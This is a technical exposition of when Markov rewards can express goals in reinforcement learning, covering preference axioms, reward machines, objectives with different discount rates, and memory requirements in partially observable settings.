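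The test assumes that rewards can take any numerical value. If Alice has to choose from a finite list of values, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists. She also has to know the environment. A task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them.

Abel and colleagues used the test to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. For each data point they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, usually in an environment with four states, three actions and a fixed, randomly chosen transition rule. They varied the numbers of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed. In nearly every setting, some tasks were inexpressible. More tasks met the weaker standard than the stricter one. The clearest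 trend was that fewer tasks were expressible when the acceptable policies differed more, as one would expect from the condition about changing one action at a time.

The researchers warn that these trends may be specific to the environments they chose. Random sets of policies are also unlikely to resemble the goals that people give machines, so we can't infer from the experiment how often a real designer would have this problem.

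They also trained a Q-learning agent on the grid with the goal and the fire, where moves sometimes slipped sideways. Alice accepted two policies, both extremely cautious near the fire. With a reward computed by the linear program, the agent quickly learned one of them. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned more slowly and did not always reach an acceptable policy.

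### What a Markov reward assumes about preferences

Bowling and colleagues approach the problem from the other direction and ask what preferences must be like for a Markov reward to express them. They consider preferences between lotteries, which assign probabilities to histories. The economists' standard theory of rational choice, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
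- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than the same coin toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u over histories such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This already gives a reward. Let t be a transition, which consists of one observation and one action, and let h·t be the history h followed by t. The reward for t after h is the utility it adds:

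r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant. For the plant owner, u could be the number of days with exactly one watering. Watering in the evening then earns +1 if the plant was not watered that morning and −1 if it was. In general, such a reward may depend on the entire history, so an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

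To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. For every transition t, there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that for all lotteries A and B, the agent is indifferent between two mixtures:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

Here t·A means that t happens first and is followed by A. In terms of utility, the axiom is easier to read:

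u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B))

If the same experience comes before two possible futures, it may shrink the difference in value between them, but it cannot reverse it. Now let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and call u(t) the reward r(t). The equation becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(A)

This is a discounted sum in which each reward depends only on the current transition. Bowling and colleagues prove that such a reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms. They also wrote the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Their discount factor can vary between transitions, whereas Abel and colleagues use a fixed one.

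The plant owner's preferences break the fifth axiom. Let A be "water this evening" and B be "wait this evening". She prefers A after a dry morning and B after a morning watering, so u(t·A) − u(t·B) is positive when t is the dry morning and negative when t is the morning watering. But u(A) − u(B) doesn't depend on t, and γ(t) is never negative, so the equation can't hold for both mornings. The robot that circles the obstacle breaks the axiom in the same way.

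The example with the unreachable state conflicts with an assumption that Bowling and colleagues make about policies, though it breaks none of the axioms. They assume that preferences between policies depend only on the histories the policies produce, so the agent or designer must be indifferent between two policies that always lead to the same histories. Alice might reasonably care about what Bob would do in a situation that never arises, such as a child running in front of him, and she could make this count by giving the situation a small chance of happening.

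The theorem also applies to objective goals, with the designer's observations replacing the agent's. Whether preferences satisfy the fifth axiom therefore depends on whose observations make up the history. If the plant owner reads a note each evening about what the robot did that morning, she can base a Markov reward on her own observations, even though the robot's camera shows only the clock.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had earlier proposed three axioms of increasing strength for environments whose state is Markov:

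| Axiom | What it requires | Utility of transition t followed by trajectory τ |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | The past doesn't change which of two futures is better | r(t) + m(t) · u(τ), with m(t) positive |
| Additivity | Each part of a trajectory can be optimised separately | r(t) + u(τ) |
| Path-obliviousness | Only the first and last states matter | φ(last state) − φ(first state) |

Chess and freestyle swimming are path-oblivious because only the final result counts, whereas judges in gymnastics and diving score the whole performance. Bowling and colleagues prove that memorylessness is equivalent to their fifth axiom, given the four standard axioms and provided that γ(t) can exceed 1.

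### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate study three classes of task that designers might want to use and find that Markov rewards cannot express most of the tasks in each class.

In a multi-objective task, an agent has several reward functions and a rule for trading them off. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can express such a task only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Suppose a robot can water one of two plants at each step, and its owner wants to maximize the smaller of the two plants' average shares of water. If the robot waters the first plant with probability p, that smaller share is the minimum of p and 1 − p, so the best choice is p = ½. A weighted sum, w₁p + w₂(1 − p), cannot single out this choice, because unequal weights favor watering only one plant and equal weights make every policy equally good. Except in trivial cases, a single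 Markov reward also cannot express strict priorities between objectives, or goals of the form "do as well as possible on this while keeping that above a threshold".

Risk-averse agents prefer a reliable result to a gamble with a higher average. For example, most people would rather have $900,000 than an even chance of $2,000,000. Economists often model this by applying a curved utility function to the total payoff, so that each additional dollar counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all trajectories in the same order, their totals can differ only by a constant and a scale factor. A designer therefore can't write a Markov reward that reproduces a curved utility function in every environment. This is because whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already earned.

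This result depends on using a fixed discount factor. Take the exponential utility 1 − e^(−αG), where α is positive and G is the undiscounted total reward. If the agent earns r now and G later, its utility is

1 − e^(−α(r + G)) = (1 − e^(−αr)) + e^(−αr) · (1 − e^(−αG))

This has the memoryless form r(t) + m(t) · u(τ), with m(t) = e^(−αr). With this utility, past earnings don't affect which future gambles are worth taking, so the agent doesn't need to remember them. Some forms of risk aversion can therefore be expressed if the discount can vary between transitions.

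The third class consists of modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do rather than what it does. An example is "always be able to return to the start". A designer who knows the environment can find all the states from which there is no way back and penalise entering them. Skalse and Abate prove that for any modal task and any particular environment, some ordinary reward expresses the task. But if the task's dependence on what is possible makes a real difference, no single reward expresses it in all environments. Remembering the past does not solve this problem, because the robot could remember everywhere it has been and still not know whether a door locks behind it.

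### A penalty for variance

Bowling and colleagues describe a simple case in which a risk-averse agent needs memory. Chance first gives the agent a payment of 0 or 1, with equal probability. The agent then picks a second payment, also 0 or 1, in a state that doesn't record the first. Its score is the average total minus λ times the variance of the total, where λ is a number that measures how much it dislikes variation. It can follow four fixed rules:

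| Rule for the second payment | Possible totals | Average | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 − 0.25λ |
| Always pick 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 − 0.25λ |
| Pick the same as the first | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 − λ |
| Pick the opposite of the first | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Picking the opposite beats always picking 1 when 1 > 1.5 − 0.25λ, that is, when λ > 2. An agent that doesn't remember the first payment can't follow this rule, and choosing at random doesn't help because it adds variance. Every Markov reward has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so no Markov reward on this state has "pick the opposite" as its only optimal policy.

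Recording the reward earned so far would be enough to follow the rule. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) uses the same addition to the state for agents that have to match the whole distribution of an expert's returns. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a related problem where only the best of an agent's k attempts counts. Policies that use the history can do better by a constant factor than any that use only the current state, time step and attempt number. An agent that already has a good result can try something riskier for a better one, because a failed attempt doesn't lower its score.

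### Are these preferences irrational?

It may not matter that rewards cannot express such preferences if a rational agent would not have them. This argument is persuasive for the variance penalty. Suppose the first payment is 1. The agent could pick 1 again and have a total of 2 for certain. Instead, it plans to pick 0, which gives up a sure gain just to match the total it would have had if the first payment had been different. Bowling and colleagues propose a principle called sequential consistency, which rules this out by requiring that what is best after a given history not depend on alternatives that didn't happen.

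A strong variance penalty also makes the agent turn down some gambles that could only benefit it. If λ = 4, a certain total of 0 scores 0, but an even chance of 0 or 2 scores 1 − 4 = −3, so the agent prefers the certain 0. This breaks the independence axiom, so no reward, even one that depends on the whole history, can reproduce all of the agent's preferences between lotteries. A reward that uses memory can still single out the best rule in the table.

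Goals with a limit on some average can have the same problem. Suppose a robot may use one litre of water a day on average, and a coin toss each morning determines how thirsty the plants are. The robot might use two litres after heads because it would have used none after tails. If there is only one day and the coin lands heads, the robot never saves that water. Over many days, it does save water after tails, so the rule makes more sense. Bowling and colleagues show that limits on expected totals can break independence, continuity and sequential consistency.

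The plant owner's preferences come from a utility function over histories, so they satisfy all four standard axioms. They violate only the fifth, and wanting a plant watered once a day at either time is not irrational. The same is true of someone who prefers a certain $900,000 to an even chance of $2,000,000.

Combining two ordinary rewards can produce a goal that requires memory. Skalse and Abate cite a result by Silviu Pitis and colleagues about agents that maximise the sum of several rewards with different discount factors. Suppose one reward has a discount factor of 0.5 and the other 0.9. They have equal weight at first, but after five steps their weights are about 0.03 and 0.59. To stick to its original plan, the agent has to know how much time has passed, which it wouldn't need to know if it had only one of the rewards.

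People also seem to care about the order of events. *Subjective functions* (2025) reviews experiments in which people preferred rising payments to falling ones, even when this meant a lower total income. These findings don't prove that people's goals are non-Markovian, because a multiplier above 1, which memorylessness permits, would also favour later payments. To rule this out, an experiment would have to show that how much someone values this year's pay depends on what they earned last year.

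*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) makes a case for giving up continuity, one of the four standard axioms. An outcome may be so bad that any chance of it, however small, is worse than any safe alternative. Continuity then fails, because no mixture of the disaster and a very good outcome is exactly as good as a mediocre one. The paper replaces the single reward with a pair of numbers, and the agent uses the second only to break ties in the first. In one example, an agent gives up a high reward for a safer route, but takes the higher reward when both routes are equally safe. The drawback is that exact ties are rare, so a robot with these preferences would stay in its cupboard all day if that lowered the chance of disaster by one in a billion.

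Another reply is that the goals are fine but the designer has chosen a state that records too little. Abel and colleagues answer that they deliberately take the environment and its states as given, and that allowing rewards to depend on history raises the question of whether the state should change too. The plant owner's goal would be expressible if the state recorded what the robot did that morning. Whether a goal can be expressed therefore depends on the state as well as the goal, and a designer who can't change the state still can't express this goal with a reward on the current state.

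Designers can also specify goals without using a Markov reward. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of doing so by the orderings of policies they can express. Several can each express tasks that the others cannot. The most expressive include arbitrary functions of the whole trajectory, but the researchers suspect there is no practical way to optimise these in general.

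## Adding memory to the state so that such goals can be expressed

The plant owner can solve her problem with one extra bit, which shows the robot each evening whether it watered the plant that morning. The robot now has three states: morning, evening after watering, and evening after waiting. With two actions in each, the number of deterministic policies rises from 4 to 8. The owner gives a reward of 1 in the evening if the robot waters after waiting or waits after watering, and 0 otherwise.

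Four of the eight policies water exactly once a day and earn the reward every evening. The other four water twice a day or never, and earn nothing. The four good policies produce only two patterns of behaviour. For example, a robot that waters every morning never reaches the state "evening after waiting", so what it would do there makes no difference.

The earlier impossibility proof relied on the evening reward being the same whatever happened in the morning. With the bit, the reward can depend on both choices, so the owner can give each of the four ways of spending a day any value she likes. She could just as easily reward the robot for watering twice or not at all.

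For the robot that should keep moving in the same direction, the state (x, y) becomes (x, y, d), where d is the direction of its latest move. A robot that entered a cell from the west is now in a different state from one that entered it from the south. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for any first move and for any later move in direction d. Adding d also works for the robot that circles an obstacle, because its position and latest direction together show whether it is going clockwise or counterclockwise.

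The larger state also gives the robot more to learn. On a three-by-three grid with a fixed start, the number of states rises from 9 to as many as 37, and the number of deterministic policies rises from about 262,000 to as many as 2 × 10²².

### Working out what to remember from a description of the goal

In these examples it is easy to see what the state lacks. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove gave a method that works this out automatically. The designer writes the goal as formulas in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Their logic describes only the past and present, because they think an agent should be rewarded for what has actually happened. It adds four expressions to the usual "and", "or" and "not": "previously", "once" (at some time up to now), "always" (at every time up to now) and "since". The designer attaches a number to each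 formula, and the agent receives that number as reward at every step where the formula is true.

Small changes to a formula can change the goal. Let G mean that the robot delivers coffee and C that someone asks for it:

- "G" rewards every delivery, whether or not anyone asked.
- "G, and not previously once G" rewards only the first delivery ever.
- "G, and once C" rewards every delivery after the first request, including deliveries nobody wanted.
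- "G, and previously (not G since C)" rewards only the first delivery after a request.

The algorithm gives each state a label that summarises the relevant past. It determines what the labels must contain by working backwards from the reward formula, computing what must have been true one step earlier for the formula to be true now. Suppose the robot earns a reward for delivering coffee exactly two steps after a request. The original process has four states, one for each combination of request or no request and delivery or no delivery.

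If there is no delivery now, the label only has to record whether there was a request one step ago, because that could matter at the next step. If there is a delivery, the label must also record whether there was a request two steps ago, because that determines the reward. The two states without a delivery therefore need two labels each and the two with a delivery need four each, which makes 12 labelled states. Recording both earlier steps in every state would take 16.

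The algorithm then follows every possible transition from each starting state and creates labelled states as it reaches them. A final step can merge labelled states whose differences never affect a reward. Bacchus and colleagues prove that the result is an ordinary MDP, and that its best policy is also the best for the original problem. The agent can update the label using only the states it observes.

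How much memory must be added to the state depends on the goal. "G has been true at least once" needs one bit, however long the agent runs. But "P was true n steps ago" needs a record of whether P was true at each of the last n steps, which can require 2ⁿ distinct memory values, or over a million when n is 20.

Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, describe a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. They point out that a smaller MDP takes more work to construct but is easier to solve. Their method constructs labelled states only when the planner reaches them, so it spends no time on parts of the problem the planner never considers.

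Later work, such as *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017), used more expressive logics. That paper also points out that an agent rewarded only when the whole sequence is complete has nothing to guide it on the way, and suggests rewarding the right behaviour earlier. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) addresses reinforcement learning, where a designer's reward may depend on history although the agent expects a Markov reward.

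### Reward machines

A reward machine is a small device that follows the agent's progress through a task and determines its rewards. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, start with a set of events that the agent can detect, and a labelling function L that lists the events in each transition from s to s′ under action a. The machine itself is a tuple (U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ):

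- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the one in which the machine starts.
- F is a finite set of terminal states, which end the task.
- δᵤ(u, σ) is the machine state that follows u when the events σ occur.
- δᵣ(u) is the reward function that applies while the machine is in state u. In a simple reward machine, δᵣ(u, σ) is just a number.

Take the task "fetch coffee, then go to the office". The machine is in u₀ while the robot has no coffee, in u₁ while it is carrying coffee, and in a terminal state once the robot has delivered it. One run might go like this:

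| Step | Robot enters | Machine state before | Machine state after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Office | u₀ | u₀ | 0 |
| 2 | Corridor | u₀ | u₀ | 0 |
| 3 | Coffee station | u₀ | u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | Corridor | u₁ | u₁ | 0 |
| 5 | Office | u₁ | terminal | 1 |

The robot enters the office at steps 1 and 5, but only the second visit earns a reward. No reward that depends only on the robot's position and action could distinguish these visits. If the state is instead the pair (s, u), where s is the robot's position and u is its memory of what has happened so far, the reward is Markov.

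There are |S| × |U| such pairs. In a building with 100 cells, the coffee task has 200 combined states. The formal construction also pairs each cell with the terminal state, which adds another 100 in which the task is already over. A task that requires both coffee and mail, in either order, needs four machine states, for carrying neither, only coffee, only mail, or both. A task that requires ten items in any order would need 1,024 machine states.

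An agent that knows its reward machine can make up for some of this extra size. After every move, it can calculate what the same move would have earned in each of the other machine states, and learn from those imagined experiences too. A robot that reaches the office without coffee also learns how to get there with coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with this addition still finds an optimal policy, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

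### What a finite machine cannot track

A reward machine can't keep a count that has no upper limit. Suppose a robot borrows books from a library and must later return exactly as many as it borrowed. If the machine has m states, two of the m + 1 counts from 0 to m must leave it in the same state. The machine then gives the same rewards for the same number of returns in both cases, although the correct number is different. Two states are enough to record whether the number of books the robot still has is odd or even, and with a limit of 100 books, 101 states are enough to record the exact number.

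Several researchers have extended reward machines to remove this limit. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) lets the machine store values in variables, so a designer can ask a robot to go any distance north and then the same distance south. The resulting machine may have infinitely many states.

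*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to a reward machine, a list where items can be added or removed only at the top. In one task, a robot has to find treasure in a maze and then retrace its path to the exit. The machine adds each outward move to the stack. As the robot returns, the machine rewards it for reversing the move at the top, removes that move, and repeats this with the next.

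Even for paths of at most ten moves, there are about 1.4 million possible stacks. But the robot needs only the top item to choose its next move, so a policy based on this item has five cases to consider: four directions and an empty stack. The machine must still store the whole path to calculate the rewards. In other tasks, the lower items may also affect what the agent should do, and Varricchione and colleagues give a test for whether they do.

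Two or more counters are more powerful than a single stack. Varricchione and colleagues note that a machine with that many counters can perform any computation that a general-purpose computer can. But the agent's policy then has to cover every combination of values the counters might take.

### Other ways to specify an objective

Reward machines are among the 17 ways of specifying objectives that Subramani and colleagues compare. One counts as able to express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ordering of policies that the other can. They settle this question for all 289 ordered pairs, including each method paired with itself. Five of the methods can each express something that none of the other four can:

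| Method | What the agent maximises | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Expected discounted reward, which may depend on the machine state | A small change in policy never makes the value jump |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a formula about the whole run is true | Every run either succeeds or fails, with nothing in between |
| Limit average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | Differences that occur only early in a run do not count |
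| Regularised reinforcement learning | Expected discounted reward, minus a penalty based on the probabilities of actions | It can favour choosing at random |
| Outer nonlinear Markov reward | Some function of the expected discounted reward | It can ignore improvements above a threshold |

The linear temporal logic used here describes future behaviour, using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Consider the goal "eventually go through the door". A robot that goes through with probability 0.001 at each step will almost certainly do so eventually, so it scores 1. A robot with probability 0.0001 also scores 1, and one that never goes through scores 0. With a reward of 1 for going through the door and a discount factor of 0.99, the three policies are worth about 0.09, 0.01 and 0. Discounting therefore penalises delay, whereas the formula's score depends only on whether the robot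 ever goes through. But a formula can't rank three fixed plans as good, better and best in a fully predictable environment, because it can give each only 0 or 1.

The comparison covers only stationary policies, which choose actions by a fixed rule based on the current environment state. Subramani and colleagues chose this restriction because common algorithms such as Q-learning produce such policies. It affects some of the results. Suppose one plant robot tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to water, then does the opposite in the evening, while another tosses a new coin each time. Both water on half of all mornings and half of all evenings, so any method based only on how often each transition occurs must rank them equally. But the first robot waters exactly once every day and the second does so on only half of all days, and a reward machine can distinguish them.

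The first robot's policy is not stationary, because its evening action depends on what it did that morning. Methods based on how often transitions occur can express everything a reward machine can among stationary policies, but not among history-dependent ones. The finding about the five methods holds despite the restriction to stationary policies, because if one method can order those policies in a way that another cannot, adding more policies to the comparison doesn't change that.

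### Combining objectives with different discount rates

An agent may need memory even if none of its separate objectives does. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals, which gives these values:

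| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent decides to play today and work from tomorrow. The next day, it makes the same calculation and reaches the same decision. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that this is a general problem. Suppose the combined value is w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, where V₁ and V₂ are the values of the two objectives and the weights are fixed and not zero. Compare two possible futures that begin tomorrow, and let ΔV₁ and ΔV₂ be the differences in their values. From tomorrow's point of view, the combined difference is

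w₁ΔV₁ + w₂ΔV₂

From today's point of view it is

γ₁w₁ΔV₁ + γ₂w₂ΔV₂

If the agent's preferences today about tomorrow match those it will have tomorrow, and the combined reward is Markov, then the second expression must always equal the first multiplied by a single discount factor γ. This requires γ = γ₁ when the futures differ only on the first objective and γ = γ₂ when they differ only on the second objective, so it is possible only if γ₁ = γ₂.

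The full theorem assumes that the separate and combined preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice and stay consistent over time. It also assumes that the agent is indifferent between two options whenever they are equally good under every separate objective. Together with some technical conditions, these assumptions rule out a Markov combination of objectives whose discount factors may differ. The same difficulty could arise for a household robot that serves a couple if one partner is more patient than the other.

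The solution is to keep each objective's weight in the state and multiply it by that objective's discount factor after each step. Both weights start at 1, so on the first day play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. On the second day the weights are 0.5 and 0.9, so play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The agent now works, and the value of work relative to play keeps growing. This method adds one number per objective to the state, far less than a full history. This particular agent could follow the plan with only a single bit that records whether the first day is over.

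An agent without memory can avoid procrastinating by working every day, which gets it 3.00. In this example, the Markov restriction therefore lowers the best achievable value by only 0.20, or about 6 per cent. The theorem doesn't establish how large the loss is in general, and Pitis leaves that question to future work.

Carrying the weights forward also lets the first day's preferences determine everything that follows, which may be undesirable if preferences change. Pitis suggests letting the old weights fade at a rate set by a number η between 0 and 1. In a second version of the example, the agent gradually comes to value a day of play every ten days. With η = 1, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.20 by the first day's standards. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 days, and then plays every tenth day. This is worth 3.105 by the same standards but suits the agent's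 later preferences better.

### Can a designer always just add memory?

If the state contains the whole history, any reward that depends on the history becomes Markov. The impossibility results may therefore seem trivial, as if the designer had simply chosen too small a state.

But some goals remain inexpressible even with a complete record. Suppose the plant owner wants the plant to have at least an even chance of surviving, and doesn't care about any improvement beyond that. If p is the probability of survival and f is any score for how things turn out, the expected score is

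p · f(survives) + (1 − p) · f(dies)

If f(survives) is larger, the expected value of f keeps rising as p goes from 0.5 to 1, so the owner can't be indifferent between those values. If it isn't larger, she has no reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.4. Subramani and colleagues use a threshold of this kind to show that some orderings of policies do not come from any function of the trajectory. The owner's preference breaks the independence axiom, so one could call it irrational, but adding memory would still not make it expressible.

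For goals that come from a score on histories, the objection is right in principle, and what matters is how much memory the goal needs. The plant robot needs only one extra bit, which is easy to add. A full history is much harder to work with because it never repeats. Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, say that extending the state usually makes it too complicated or too sparse, though researchers have trained successful game-playing agents by giving them several recent frames together.

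Adding memory to the state also requires knowing what to remember. Bacchus and colleagues write that finding a good addition generally "requires considerable cleverness", and their algorithm helps only if the designer can already write down the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) makes the same point about learning agents. A robot might be rewarded for serving food only if it has washed its hands and not dirtied them since, even though its state doesn't record this. A robot that has to learn this rule can't use a method that requires full knowledge of the reward. The paper's algorithms instead learn a small automaton from experience and add the automaton's current state to the agent's.

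Hyde and Santos learn a reward machine by looking for conflicts, where the same transition earned different rewards on different occasions. The plant robot would find one as soon as watering in the evening earned 1 on one day and 0 on another. Their method first looks for a machine with two states that explains all the conflicts, then tries three, and so on. It can find only distinctions that affected a reward in the data, so it could miss a rule about something that rarely happens.

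Memory also can't record what the agent never detects, such as whether any water reached the soil.

Each choice of memory makes some goals expressible but not others. Suppose the plant owner also wants the robot to stop watering for good once she has told it to stop. The bit that records the morning's watering doesn't help, because the robot would forget her instruction. A bit that records the instruction would fix this, but then the robot couldn't tell in the evening whether it had watered that morning. If an engineer has already limited the robot to one bit, the owner can give it either goal but not both.

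## What an agent that sees and remembers too little can pursue

A designer can compute a reward from the full environment state, but the agent has to choose its actions based on what it has seen and remembered. A reward may therefore express a goal exactly even though no policy available to the agent can achieve it.

### A sign, a corridor and a junction

Suppose a robot starts at one end of a corridor, beside a sign that points left or right with equal probability. After ten steps, it reaches a junction. A prize is in the arm the sign pointed to, and the run ends when the robot turns into either arm. The robot can read the sign only from the start, and the whole corridor looks the same.

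This goal is easy to state as a reward of 1 for reaching the prize, which is Markov because the environment state includes the prize's location. The robot can also tell whether it has succeeded, because it either finds the prize or doesn't. But nothing it can see at the junction helps it choose which way to go.

If a memoryless robot turns left with probability p, it succeeds with probability

½ · p + ½ · (1 − p) = ½

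The result is the same for every p, so choosing at random is no better or worse than always turning left.

By the time the robot reaches the junction, it has made 11 observations: the sign, nine views of the corridor, and the junction. An observation window of ten or fewer no longer contains the sign, so the robot still succeeds only half the time. A window of 11 always works, but it would fail if the corridor were one step longer. A single stored bit, which the robot sets at the sign and then leaves alone, works for a corridor of any length.

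### Memory outside the agent

Now give the memoryless robot a piece of chalk, and suppose that it can see a line on the floor at the start from the junction. It can follow these rules:

- If the sign points left and there is no line, draw one.
- If the sign points left and there is a line, step forward.
- If the sign points right, step forward.
- In the corridor, step forward.
- At the junction, turn left if there is a line and right if there isn't.

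Each rule uses only the current observation, and the robot always finds the prize. The robot now stores the bit it needs in the environment state, writing it at the start and reading it at the junction. What an agent can pursue therefore depends on what it can change and later observe, as well as on what it stores internally.

This is an old idea in reinforcement learning. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) mentions 1999 work by Peshkin and colleagues that gave an agent a small binary memory and actions for changing it. Language models that keep notes for themselves do something similar. The drawback is that other things can change the environment too. If a cleaner wipes the floor, the robot will turn right whatever the sign said.

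The robot can also use its own actions to store the bit. Suppose it has two ways of stepping forward, one leading with its left wheel and one with its right, and its agent state includes its last action. It can lead with the wheel that matches the sign, repeat that step down the corridor, and turn to the same side at the junction.

### Belief states

One bit is enough in this maze because the sign is always right. If the sign were sometimes wrong, the robot would do better to keep track of probabilities. A belief state does this. Let b(s) be the probability it gives to environment state s. After the agent takes action a and receives observation o, the new belief is

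b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σ T(s, a, s′) · b(s) / N

where the sum is over all states s. The sum gives the probability that the action has led to s′, before the agent takes the new observation into account. The factor O(s′, a, o) then gives more weight to states in which that observation was likely. Dividing by N, the total of the numerator over all s′, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

For example, suppose there are two signs at the start, and each independently points the right way 80 per cent of the time. The robot begins with a belief of 0.5 that the prize is on the left. If the first sign points left, this rises to 0.8. If the second also points left, it becomes

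0.8 · 0.8 / (0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2) ≈ 0.94

If the second sign points right, the belief goes back to 0.5. The corridor looks the same wherever the prize is, so the belief doesn't change on the way to the junction.

The belief state b is all an agent needs to maximise expected discounted reward. The expected reward for an action is Σ b(s) · R(s, a), which depends on the history only through b. The probabilities of the next observation also depend only on b and the action, and the update rule gives the next belief from b, the action and that observation. If two histories lead to the same belief, any plan from then on has the same expected value after both. The agent can therefore treat its belief as a Markov state.

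But the agent has to know T and O to calculate the belief. Sinha and Mahajan point out that an agent still learning how its environment works therefore can't use belief states. Even when the agent knows T and O, the calculation can demand too much computation for the small computers inside many robots.

### Keeping only the possible states

An agent could save effort by recording which environment states are possible and ignoring their probabilities. Chatterjee and Chmelík (2014), in *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics*, show that this record can be inadequate. (They use the word "belief" for the set of possible states, which contains less information than the belief state described above.)

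The agent's objective is to get a long-run average reward of 1 with probability 1. Its first action takes it to one of six states, X, X′, Y, Y′, Z or Z′, with equal probability. All six look the same to the agent. The reward is 0 in Y and Y′ and 1 in the others. The agent has two actions, a and b, and whichever it takes, all six states remain possible.

Since the set of possible states never changes after the first step, a policy based on that set can only take a every time, take b every time, or choose between them with fixed probabilities. Under each of these policies, the agent keeps returning to Y and Y′, so its average reward stays below 1. If it alternates between a and b instead, it eventually stops visiting Y and Y′ for good. The probability that it is in either state shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, so both stay in the set. To alternate, the agent has to remember its last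 action, which takes one bit.

Chatterjee and Chmelík also prove a limit on how much memory this kind of objective can require. If any policy with finite memory achieves it, then so does one with at most 2^(3|S| + |A|) memory states, where |S| is the number of environment states and |A| the number of actions. For their example, which has seven environment states including the starting one, the limit is about 8.4 million memory states, although two are enough. In the worst cases, though, the memory an agent needs does grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

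### When choosing at random helps

Suppose a robot starts at either end of a row of three cells, with a charger in the middle one. The two end cells look the same to the robot, and if it moves into a wall, it stays where it is. A memoryless robot that always goes left reaches the charger from the right end but gets stuck at the left end, and one that always goes right has the opposite problem. If the robot instead tosses a coin at every step to choose its direction, it reaches the charger with probability 1, after two steps on average. Badings and colleagues use a similar example to show that randomness can take the place of memory.

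Randomness works here because the robot can try again. In the maze it can't, because the first turn ends the run. If a wrong turn led back to the junction instead, choosing by coin toss each time would eventually get the robot to the prize there too.

Sometimes a random policy can bring the probability of success as close to 1 as we like, but never to exactly 1. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, describe an agent that observes nothing and can either wait or commit. Waiting may move it from a first state to a second. The agent reaches the target if it commits in the second state, but fails permanently if it commits while still in the first.

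Suppose each wait has an even chance of moving the agent to the second state, where it stays until it commits. If the agent commits with probability ε at each step, it succeeds with probability (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), which is about 98 per cent for ε = 0.01 and 99.8 per cent for ε = 0.001. Success becomes more likely as ε shrinks, but at ε = 0 the agent waits forever and never succeeds, so there is no best policy. Memory saves time but doesn't make success certain. An agent that counts ten waits and then commits succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time in 11 steps, whereas the memoryless agent with ε = 0.01 takes about 100 steps on average to commit.

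### Finding out whether a goal is achievable

A designer might hope for a program that takes any POMDP and target and works out whether some policy can reach the target. Whether such a program can exist depends on how reliable the policy has to be and how much memory it may use. Asadi and colleagues summarise the known results:

| Can some policy reach the target... | With no limit on memory | With a fixed amount of memory |
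|---|---|---|
| with probability 1? | EXPTIME-complete | NP-complete |
| with probability as close to 1 as we like? | Undecidable | NP-complete |
| with at least some given probability, such as 0.9? | Undecidable | ETR-complete |

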